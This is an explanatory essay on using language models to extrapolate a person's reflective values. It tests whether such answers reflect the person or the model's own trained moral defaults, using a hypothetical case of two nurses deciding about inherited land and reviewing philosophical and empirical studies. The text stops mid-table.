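# Telling a person's extrapolated values from a language model's own moral defaults

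## What it means to extrapolate a person's values with a language model

People often want things that they would stop wanting if they learned a relevant fact or thought for longer. *Extrapolated volition* is what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), while looking for something safe to ask of a future superintelligent machine. Language models now make a modest version easy to attempt. Anyone can give a chatbot a few interviews with a person, ask what that person would think about a moral question after reflection, and get a fluent reply. Such a reply is an *extrapolation*, meaning a model's statement of what a particular person would value or judge after more information and reflection.

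No set of interviews covers everything. On questions the interviews don't cover, the model can fill in moral views from its training, and a reader of the finished paragraph can't easily tell those views from the person's own.

### Extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky explains the idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his *volition*. A helper who knows where the diamond is would not help Fred by handing him box A. A Fred who knew about box B would differ so little from the real one that nobody notices they are inferring what he would want. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, gives a more everyday example, in which a friend asks for orange juice and you bring lemonade because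 that is all the refrigerator holds.

Extrapolating a person's values is easiest when they only lack facts. A harder example in the same entry is someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Another is a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts out of goodness but would change his mind if he could see how much bitterness towards their wearers drives him. Some inputs might change a person's mind by damaging it, so the entry's condition is that only arguments the person would endorse as valid should count. Closely related ideas in academic philosophy include reflective equilibrium (Rawls and Goodman), in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and the ideal adviser theories of Harsanyi and Railton, which are based on what a better-informed version of the person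 would want for them.

Yudkowsky also offered three rough quantities that are still useful for judging such an inference. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. For people helping other people, he recommended only short distances, so a helper should defer to someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

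He actually proposed that a machine extrapolate humankind collectively, including the influence people would have on one another as they grew, and act where many volitions strongly agreed. He thought that separate individual volitions were a bad starting point, because the programmers would then have to get the rules for how those volitions interact right on the first try. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people still often use the term for the idealized wishes of a single person. The collective procedure is designed to find agreement between people, but when a model extrapolates people one at a time, agreement might come from the people or from the model that wrote all the answers.

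### Two nurses and a piece of land

Ruth and Maureen are hypothetical retired nurses in their early seventies, from the same rural region and with the same education and politics. Each inherited land from a father who asked her, before he died, to keep it, and each told him she would. Each now asks a language model whether, on reflection, she would sell the land and give the money to malaria prevention.

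They differ in one respect that bears on the answer. Ruth holds that a promise to the dead binds just as a promise to the living does. Maureen holds that a promise ends when the person who received it dies. Here is a reply (also invented) that a model might return to both:

> On reflection, you would probably want to both honour your father's memory and help others. After talking it through with your family, you might keep the part of the land that meant most to him, sell the rest, and give a meaningful share of the proceeds to malaria prevention.

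The paragraph is kind and sensible, but nothing that either woman is known to believe leads to its compromise. Ruth promised to keep the land, and selling most of it breaks that promise. Maureen's view of promises gives her no reason to hold any of it back. One of them may still choose the compromise.

### The record, the question and the reflection step

An extrapolation of this kind has three parts, and each can have gaps.

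The first is the *personal record*, everything the model receives about the person. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of what this record might contain. It proposes a personal moral adviser called iSAGE, a language model trained further on material from one individual. That material could include written reflections on ethical topics, social media activity, answers to ethics questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, speech recordings and traces of behaviour. The paper describes its contribution as theoretical, and Giubilini and colleagues had not tested whether a model could turn such material into personal moral guidance.

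Even a long record can miss the relevant value. Ruth might have talked for three hours about nursing, church and her brothers without mentioning promises. Other gaps are harder to fill by interviewing. Giubilini and colleagues argue that some values take shape only when a person chooses, in which case the interviewer may have nothing to find yet.

The second part is the question. "Would I sell the land?" doesn't specify what the land is worth, who would buy it, whether Ruth's children need the money, why her father wanted it kept, or whether a partial sale counts as an answer. The bland compromise relied on that last omission, offering a third option when the choice was between selling and keeping.

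The third part is the *reflection step*, which moves from what the person thinks now to what they would think after reflection. It is easy to leave out by accident. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular values, includes a prompt that lists three things a user has said or endorsed: introducing a wealth tax, wanting to report someone for parking illegally, and joining a local union. The model must infer the user's values and their strength, then answer a question about giving a large sum to charity at the cost of a luxury the user has been saving for. This question is similar to the nurses' question. But the prompt contains only the record and the question, so the model's answer is a guess at what the user would say now. Success at this task would not show that a model can say what the user would think after reflection.

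*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the two tasks. If someone agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not be harmed, one can infer that they probably also agree that dogs should not be harmed. This inference fills in an unobserved part of what the person already believes. Yudkowsky's extrapolation goes further by correcting the person's errors, and it may reach views they do not currently hold.

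To extrapolate Ruth's values, someone has to decide which facts she learns (such as the price of a bed net or the number of deaths it prevents), which arguments she hears, in what order, and which of them would move her. Philosophers also dispute whether reflection has a single endpoint. When one instruction to a model covers the whole step, the model makes all of these choices, and its own moral leanings can enter through them without appearing as moral claims. For example, it may just report that Ruth found a certain argument persuasive. Yudkowsky called the procedure that gets from knowledge of a person to their volition the "dynamic", and he warned that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also apply it to a process that imagines a person replaced by a potted plant and interprets the movement of the leaves.

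### Where a model's defaults come from

A *model default* is the answer a model gives to a moral question when it has no information about the person asking. *Substitution* means filling a gap in a person's values with the model default and presenting the result as the person's own view. Any model that can answer moral questions has defaults, which it develops in roughly two stages.

In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after their later training and found that distinct internal representations of moral concerns already existed after pretraining, and that later training selectively rewired them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, the scoring models that developers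 use to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. Two of these came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models and 54 wordings of such prompts, the Llama group tended to favour words about individual achievement and the Gemma group words about relationships. The underlying pretrained models showed the same split.

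The standard mathematics of this training makes the persistence less surprising. Ideally, tuning a base model on a reward produces

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model's leanings stay in the product as a factor. They can also enter a second time through $r$, since developers usually build the reward model out of a language model too. One-word answers are admittedly a long way from a decision about a father's land.

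The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama and Qwen models through this stage, asking them 550 value-laden questions at intervals and having another model classify each reply as support, neutral or oppose. Most of the change in stance came early, when the models learned from example conversations. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an older chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. The same model moved towards supporting immigration when trained on another dataset, Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the new model picked up the older chatbot's habit of noncommittal replies from the WildChat conversations. They conclude that later training on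 preferences, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rarely changes the stances already set, although one such method raised support on climate change by 0.27 in their own results.

The preferences can come from human raters or from a document. *Claude's new constitution* describes the second approach at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic uses a written statement of values to guide several stages of training. Claude uses the same statement to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, which Anthropic can then use to train later versions.

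A language model's default can exaggerate an imbalance in the opinions it was trained on. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions where two demographic groups give different majority answers, and varied the share of examples that took each group's side. If 70% of the examples sided with one group, then on questions the training covered, the model sided with that group in more than 70% of the answers where it took either side. The models leaned less towards the better-represented group on questions outside the training. When the models reasoned before answering, they still leaned towards that group, but the exaggeration mostly went away. The training probably didn't cover the land question, so the exaggeration may matter less for Ruth than for someone asking about abortion.

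Training on human feedback may help explain why the default so often sounds like the paragraph above. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of how models advise people, names it as one plausible cause of validating, hedging and harm-avoiding advice, and cites evidence that models tend to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites several earlier findings that preference training narrows the range of ideas models express. None of this work asked a model to extrapolate anyone's values, but it makes a shared compromise answer to Ruth and Maureen likely enough to be worth checking for.

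### Three generic answers that can pass for a personal one

The model default is one of several answers that can be mistaken for a person's extrapolated values. Suppose, using invented figures, that answers to the land question run from 0 (certainly keep it) to 100 (certainly sell and give). A model given no information about the asker answers 50, the partial sale. A representative sample of adults averages 30; this is the *item mean*, the average human answer to one question. Retired nurses of Ruth and Maureen's age, region and politics average 40, and an extrapolation that gives either woman that figure because of those traits is a *group stereotype*. After real reflection, Ruth would answer 5 and Maureen would answer 85.

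The example makes the two women alike on paper so that all three generic answers are the same for both. It is still useful to distinguish these answers because they mislead in different ways. If a model moves from its default of 50 to 40 on reading "retired nurse", its answer looks personalized when compared only with the default, but the shift reflects nothing about Ruth that isn't equally true of Maureen. Liu and colleagues had to use each group's majority answer to represent the group, and they acknowledge that this hides disagreement among its members. That is acceptable in a study of groups, but someone extrapolating Ruth's values needs to know how she differs from other members of her group. The item mean has another problem, since surveys supply averages of what people think now. An average of reflective answers would require respondents who had done the reflecting.

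Suppose the model gives Ruth and Maureen the same paragraph. That is a reason to check whether it has substituted its own values for theirs, but it isn't proof, since the two women may really agree. Ruth might recall that her father only wanted to keep the land from a quarry company, and conclude that selling most of it to a neighbour who will farm it keeps her word. Maureen, who feels bound by nothing, might realize that she loves the orchard and would miss it. Both would then keep a part, sell the rest and give money away, for very different reasons. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because it can compose a plausible reason for either woman after the fact.

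## Which gaps a model may fill and which only the person can

Every extrapolation fills gaps, and a lot of the filling is harmless. A model may fill a gap only if the person's own views, together with facts anyone could check, settle the answer. If Ruth never mentioned the price of a bed net, for example, a model can look it up, but it can't look up how many lives she thinks would justify breaking a promise.

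One way to apply this standard is to imagine two careful people who disagree about ethics. Perhaps one thinks it's sentimental to keep promises to the dead, and the other would never break such a promise. Both get the same record and try to answer for Ruth. If they fill a gap the same way, the answer probably comes from the record, but if each fills it with their own view, only Ruth can fill it.

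### Six kinds of gap

The land question contains at least six kinds of gap.

| Gap | Example | What would license a model to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | What the land would sell for | Good evidence for the fact |
| An undrawn inference | Ruth thinks promises to the dead bind, so she should think this one does | Premises she holds, and no extra moral premise |
| A known commitment in a new case | Whether leasing the land to a farmer counts as keeping it | Similar cases where she has already drawn the line |
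| The weight between two commitments | Her promise against the lives the money could save | Past choices between the same things at similar stakes |
| The choice of how to reflect | Whether she thinks it over alone, with family or with a philosopher | Her own instructions, or her settled habits |
| A new value | Coming to care about strangers as much as about family | Nothing in the record; she has to adopt it |

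Philosophers usually start with missing facts. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) uses the example of a poisoned glass, which nobody would want to drink from if they knew about the poison. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In both cases, supplying the missing fact leaves the person's values unchanged. But the way a model presents facts can still influence the answer. If it describes a child's death from malaria at length and gives the father's reasons half a sentence, the selection may favour selling even if every fact is true.

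A valid argument shows that someone can't consistently accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Ruth might believe that promises to the dead are binding, and also that nobody should let a child die for the sake of a field. If she noticed the conflict, she could revise either belief. A model can point out the conflict, but it needs evidence about Ruth to predict how she would resolve it.

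To apply a person's commitment to a new case, the model needs evidence of what the commitment means to them. Suppose Ruth once promised her husband that she would keep his workshop, rented it to a carpenter after he died, and felt that she had kept her word. She would then probably see leasing the land as keeping it. Without a case like this, the model has to supply its own interpretation of "keep", and a loose one conveniently allows a compromise.

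A model is most likely to put in its own view unnoticed when it decides how much weight a person gives each of their values. From Ruth's record, the model can conclude that she would see selling as breaking a promise. It can't yet conclude that she would refuse to sell, because she may think that saving lives justifies breaking promises. She may once have broken a solemn promise to her sister so that she could stay with a dying patient. That would be useful evidence, but the patient was in front of her and the children are far away, and the record may not show whether distance matters to her.

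Maureen's record leaves almost as much open, though hers looks like the easier case. Her view that the promise has ended removes one reason for keeping the land, but it doesn't give her a reason to choose malaria prevention over her own children, a local hospice or a new roof. If the model predicts that she would sell and give the money away, it may be adding a commitment to distant strangers that isn't in her record.

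### What a fully informed adviser could settle

It would help if a better-informed version of Ruth could settle the weights for her. Ideal-adviser accounts in philosophy try to define a person's good by what such a version of them would want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Peter Railton's definition, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want or pursue if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information about themselves and their circumstances, and made no errors of thought or of means-to-ends reasoning. The adviser wants things for the actual person, with all their limits, so a fully informed Ruth, who has no use for a book about malaria, might still want the real Ruth to read one.

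Michael Smith gives a related account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Roughly, a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Such views appeal partly because they connect a person's good to what can motivate that person. Loeb expresses the worry about the alternatives by asking why people should take an interest in their own good if it need have nothing to do with their motivations.

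Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares possible lives has to know what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. Someone who remembers thirty years as a nightclub singer can't experience a sheltered religious upbringing the way a child in it does. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the result is a series of verdicts from different standpoints, with no obvious rule for combining them. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations the theory removes are part of what enables people to value things as they do.

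Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two objections. The first is that an adviser who fully understands other people's feelings may need capacities for empathy that the real person lacks, and the real person may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it. The second is that there may be no coherent adviser. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer one.

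These objections don't rule out every form of informed reflection. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options, and that she might accept an account based on what a person can know. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which the person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. She also complains that the theory ties people to their current motivations and so can't handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers this in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. Sobel's argument is also somewhat weaker if an adviser only has to make rough comparisons and can leave some lives unranked, as people do when they choose careers.

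In a prompt, "what would Ruth think after a calm week with these six facts?" is a better question than "what would Ruth think if she knew everything?" An all-knowing Ruth may not be a possible person, and the model would have to make up much of her personality. People who know Ruth could at least argue about what she would think after that week.

### Who decides how to reflect

Even in a calm week, Ruth's answer may depend on whom she talks to and what she reads first. Full information doesn't remove this problem, because two versions of Ruth could learn all the same things in different orders and come to care about different things.

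If a person's values simply are whatever the right reflection would produce, no one can check a method of reflection against an independent standard, as an engineer can check a thermometer against the actual temperature. Preferring a calm Ruth's conclusions to a grieving Ruth's already involves judging which state deserves trust, and she may see what she owes her father most clearly when she is grieving. A model that picks the procedure has therefore made a value judgment for her before it considers the land question.

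The main argument for giving people authority over their own reflection is that a conclusion isn't Ruth's reflective view if it comes from a process she would reject, however well informed the process is. Yudkowsky expresses a version of this idea in the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". His procedure first identifies which of a person's desires they would want it to count, then works out what those desires imply. In his example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but the real cause is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, so Yudkowsky leaves the wish to kill Steve out of Fred's volition.

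The person's authority can't settle everything either. Ruth may have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, or may refuse to hear anything about malaria because she suspects it would upset her. Asking an idealized Ruth to choose the process is circular, since someone would first have to decide how to idealize her. Her approval afterwards isn't enough, because successful brainwashing would also leave her grateful. A similar example on LessWrong is a pill that makes you want to kill people. The pill wouldn't make killing right, because the extrapolation has to start from the mind you actually have.

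A reasonable compromise is to move in small steps and let the person accept each one before the next. Ruth agrees to hear the facts about malaria, then decides whether she also wants to hear a philosopher argue that the dead can't hold anyone to anything. Her conclusions may still depend on the order of the steps, but she can object before she has moved far from her current views. A model that has only a record can't get this consent, but it can use whatever the record shows about how Ruth makes up her mind and state which process it assumed so that she can disagree.

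### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's three quantities are names for the ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them, so they work better as a checklist than as measurements.

Suppose Ruth's reflection is less settled than the earlier example assumed. On the scale from keeping the land (0) to selling it (100), ten reasonable procedures put her at about 5 in six cases and about 70 in four. The average is 31, which is far from all ten results but almost the same as the item mean of 30. Reporting only that average would make her look like everyone else and hide the *spread*, which shows that she is torn. Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can narrow or widen the spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if they are unsure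 what kind of person to become, that uncertainty can affect hundreds of other decisions.

Ruth's answer would show *muddle* if selling the land would make her feel she had betrayed her father and keeping it would make her feel she had let children die. Running the model more times won't remove this conflict if it is really hers.

*Distance* has three grades. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's definition also includes how firm the steps to the conclusion were.

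Distance is separate from uncertainty in the 2004 text, where spread and muddle add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. A conclusion could be far from what Ruth thinks now and still be quite determinate if every reasonable path led to it. Distance weakens the case for acting on a conclusion, and it does so more for a specific recommendation than for a warning. If distant versions of Ruth would regret the sale, that may be a good reason to wait, but their insisting on it for reasons she can't follow would be a much weaker reason to sell, especially since she probably couldn't buy the land back.

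When chaos is too high, Yudkowsky's machine leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely, rather than guessing. When the values belong to one living person, such as Ruth, the model can leave the gap open in its answer or ask her, which is better than asking a programmer.

Repeated runs of a model are a poor way to estimate any of this. If a model recommends the partial sale in 98 runs out of 100, the spread of its output is low, but Ruth's own spread could be any size, because a strong default in the model would produce the same stability.

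### If good reflection leads everyone to the same answer

So far, we have assumed that people may reach different values after reflecting. If they would all reach the same values, a model that gives Ruth and Maureen the same paragraph may have got both of them right.

There is a serious case for letting a model fill moral gaps with its own defaults. Moral realists think that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, better thinking should tend to bring people into agreement, as it does in arithmetic. Many past changes in moral opinion, such as the rejection of racial segregation on buses (Yudkowsky's example), look more like corrections than changes in taste. Smith similarly thinks that when we talk about reasons, we presuppose that fully rational people would converge in what they want. A language model has also learned from far more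 moral argument than Ruth or Maureen has read, so its default may be closer to the truth than what either of them thinks now.

Yudkowsky allowed that some moral argument might convince every human who heard it with an open mind, though he doubted that one exists. If it does, extrapolating people's values would uncover it, because hearing arguments is part of the process. Likewise, a procedure that works through Ruth's own reasons can reach a shared answer if one exists and a personal answer otherwise. Substituting the model's default gets Ruth's reflective view right only if the two happen to match.

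The realist can object to this caution because, if the model's default is correct, a clumsy extrapolation of Ruth's values may take her further from the truth than the default would. That is a fair argument for offering her the default as moral advice, but not for telling her that she would reach the same conclusion herself.

Convergence can also be partial. Norlin points out that philosophers tend to conflate how much information an adviser has with whether everyone would see things the same way with it. Someone can believe in full information and still expect different people to reach different verdicts. In describing the collective version of Yudkowsky's proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while still disagreeing about other things. So a model's prediction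 that both nurses would refuse to sell to someone who planned to poison the village well needn't raise suspicion. Selling to a decent farmer and giving the money away is a harder case.

Changing the inputs can distinguish agreement reached through reasons from a return to the model's default. If the model says that Ruth would sell because bed nets save so many lives, a tester can ask again with the assumption that the nets don't work. If the model still says she would sell and give the money to buy nets, its stated reason wasn't producing the answer. The reasoning for the two women should also differ. Ruth has to overcome or outweigh a promise that Maureen thinks has ended, so her extrapolation needs an extra step. Real people who share Ruth's view of promises should find that step persuasive.

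Researchers can also give the same record and arguments to a second model whose default is to keep the land. If the second model's Ruth keeps the land while the first model's Ruth sells, at least one of the models is probably following its default. If both reach the same answer from opposite defaults, convergence becomes more plausible. It also helps to ask questions on which nobody expects a universal answer, such as whether Maureen should spend the spring restoring the orchard or visiting her sister. Moral realism gives no reason for every extrapolated person to choose the orchard. Researchers can start simulated deliberations from opposing views to see where they end, but the same model may be generating every participant's arguments.

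Asking several models and counting their votes is tempting and usually tells you little. Most large models learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them towards similar ideas of a helpful and harmless answer. They do differ, as Christian and colleagues found with the Gemma and Llama reward models, but far less than ten independent judges might. Suppose that $k$ models each estimate Ruth's reflective answer, that their errors are equally large, and that the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. Averaging them is then only as accurate as averaging

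$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With an invented correlation of 0.8, ten models are worth about 1.2, and no number of further models would bring the total above 1.25. Agreement among people who started on opposite sides and accepted each step of the argument would be better evidence, although people who grew up in the same place share sources too.

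## How far a personal record moves a model from its defaults

To find out what a personal record adds to an extrapolation, you need to know what the model would have answered without it. Suppose a model reads three hours of interviews with Ruth and recommends the partial sale. If it recommends the same sale when it has no information about the person, the interviews may have changed only the wording.

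### Measuring the default first

A researcher can first ask the question with no personal information, many times, in several wordings and on several models, then ask again with the person's demographic traits added, and finally with the full personal record. The distance the answer moves at each stage shows which information the model responded to. In the invented figures for the land question, the default was 50 and the average for retired nurses like Ruth was 40. If adding the full record moves the model's answer for Ruth from 40 to 12, most of the change came from her interviews. If it moves the answer only to 38, the model has mostly given her a group stereotype.

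The three prompts should be identical apart from the information about the person. If only the last one asks for a reflective answer, a tester can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of asking for reflection. Two batches of answers to the same empty prompt will differ a little by chance, so movement smaller than that difference isn't evidence that the record had an effect.

Extra wordings usually help more than extra runs. If a tester uses $W$ wordings and runs each one $R$ times, the variance of the estimated default is

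$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is how much the answer varies between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ is how much it varies between runs of the same wording. Extra runs reduce only the second term, which is often small already. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a single available kidney, and put the same 14 cases to each model 60 times. Among people who answered these cases, about 17% of choices went against the majority. A model went against its own usual choice in at most about 6% of its answers, and some models did so in under 1%.

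Small changes to the prompt could still reverse these near-unanimous choices. When the researchers swapped the order of the two patients' descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Nearly all the reversals occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependants. A model can therefore have a firm default about age but not about dependants. If the default on the land question ranges from 20 to 80 depending on the wording, a tester should report that range rather than a single number.

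Earlier questions in the same conversation can also affect a model's answers. GPT-4o put drinking habits ahead of age when the conversation included its previous answers, but reversed that order when it didn't. Each run should therefore start a fresh conversation, especially if the tester is asking about both Ruth and Maureen. The tester should also record the settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In one case GPT-4o always chose the first patient at the standard temperature but always chose the second at both a lower and a higher one. Temperature alone shouldn't cause this, since it only sharpens or flattens the same preferences, so something else about those runs may have differed.

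The answer format can also change what the default looks like. Dickerson and colleagues let models flip a coin to choose between the patients. People often took that option, but most models almost never did. The same model might recommend a compromise when it writes a paragraph but firmly pick a side when it has to choose between selling and keeping, so it's worth measuring both formats.

The procedure doesn't require a correct answer, so it is unusually suitable for reflective views, where nobody has one. It can show that the record moved the model, but showing that the model moved towards the person requires a comparison, and the studies that have one nearly always use people's present answers.

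### How alike the defaults are

Models have very similar defaults on broad values, which makes it harder to expose substitution by running several of them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, called VALACT-15K. The four options in each question expressed different values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes security, achievement and benevolence. Five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies answered the questions.

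The researchers profiled each model by how often it chose each of ten values. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. Among 47 people who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is probably somewhat overstated. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in five wordings, so the human profiles contain much more noise. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. A profile of ten numbers can also hide disagreement, since two models might choose security equally often but on different questions. In another of the kidney experiments, two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always preferred the lighter drinker. Models seem to agree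 more in their broad leanings than in their answers to particular questions, so a tester should measure the default on the actual question.

The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with people's average profile, so a model that ignores the personal record can still look sensible on questions where most people agree. But correlation doesn't reflect differences in scale. Huang and colleagues found that the models' preferences were more pronounced than people's, even though the models ranked the values in nearly the same order.

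A second study, *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found that three models shared a leaning in everyday advice. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to pick one of two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-4o had already labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these labels into four broad values. They then counted how often each model chose one value over another. All three models chose "Benevolence & Connection" least often and significantly preferred "Exploration & Growth" to it. About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the options appeared in reverse order.

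If Maureen asks about her orchard and her sister, models with this leaning might favour the orchard whatever she cares about. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with people's. People may ask Reddit about a friendship mainly when it's going badly, so the option that favours connection could often be the worse one. The models also favoured security more often on posts from a women's advice forum than on posts from a careers forum, so a default measured on career questions may not apply to family land.

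A model's answers to a values questionnaire are a poor measure of its defaults. Huang and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only about 0.32. The correlation for people was 0.41, so people also show a gap between the values they profess and the values they act on.

In another test from the same study, the prompt named a value and asked for the option that best matched it. Four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% when the value was achievement. These losses are small, but a real personal record rarely states the relevant value so plainly.

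### A mega-study of digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that receives a real person's data and answers as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with the people they imitated in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. They registered the studies and outcomes in advance, so they could not pick favourable measures afterwards. The topics included hiring algorithms, redistribution of income, online privacy, misinformation and luxury goods. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies.

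These people had already answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, which took about 145 minutes on average. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The others covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, common biases in judgment and willingness to pay for products. The researchers put all of this, around 128,000 characters, into the prompt. Each twin then answered the same new questions as its human, including any variations the human had seen. The researchers hadn't designed the record to reveal moral commitments like Ruth's view of promises.

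They scored accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. They compared the full record with 14 demographic facts, no personal information, and random answers generated without a model.

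| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds respectable until you see that random answers score 0.629 and a model that knows nothing about the person scores 0.734. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by just 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. The record did more for the correlation, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because people sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

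Correlation and accuracy can give different results because a twin can rank people correctly while placing them all at the wrong level. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still off by one point, but the two people are now in the right order. On the real question behind this example, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A reanalysis of the same data using deviations from the item mean separates order from level more clearly. Someone comparing Ruth with Maureen may need only the order, but someone reporting what Ruth values also needs the level.

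In the mega-study, the personal record moved the twins' answers an average of 0.175 of the scale away from those the model gave with no personal information, and 0.132 away from those it gave with demographics alone. The average distance between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was larger, at 0.252.

The full record moved the twins' answers by 0.175 of the scale but brought them only 0.014 closer to the average person's answer, from 0.266 away with no information to 0.252. Some of the movement was random, because the researchers ran the model at a temperature that allows varied answers. Even so, movement away from the default is weak evidence of personalization when nobody has checked whether the answers moved toward the person's own.

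All these figures come from GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 they had fine-tuned on the original survey answers. None did significantly better. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on ten million human choices from psychology experiments, did worse. GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero did best, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Models newer than these may use a record better.

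Correlations were also higher for questions about personality and social behaviour than for political questions or questions where one answer makes the person look good. When one answer was flattering, the twins seemed to lean towards it. The land question has such an answer, since few people want to look indifferent to dying children.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

A prediction about a person can combine what their record suggests with a guess made before seeing the record:

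$$\text{prediction} = w \times \text{personal evidence} + (1-w) \times \text{prior}$$

The *prior* is the initial guess, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the evidence about the person. *Shrinkage* is the pull of the prediction from that evidence towards the prior. A model may not calculate anything like this internally, but the formula is useful for describing its answers.

Suppose Ruth's record alone points to 5 and Maureen's to 85. The prior might be the model default (50), the average for their group (40) or the item mean (30).

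| Prior | Ruth and Maureen when $w = 0.2$ | Ruth and Maureen when $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
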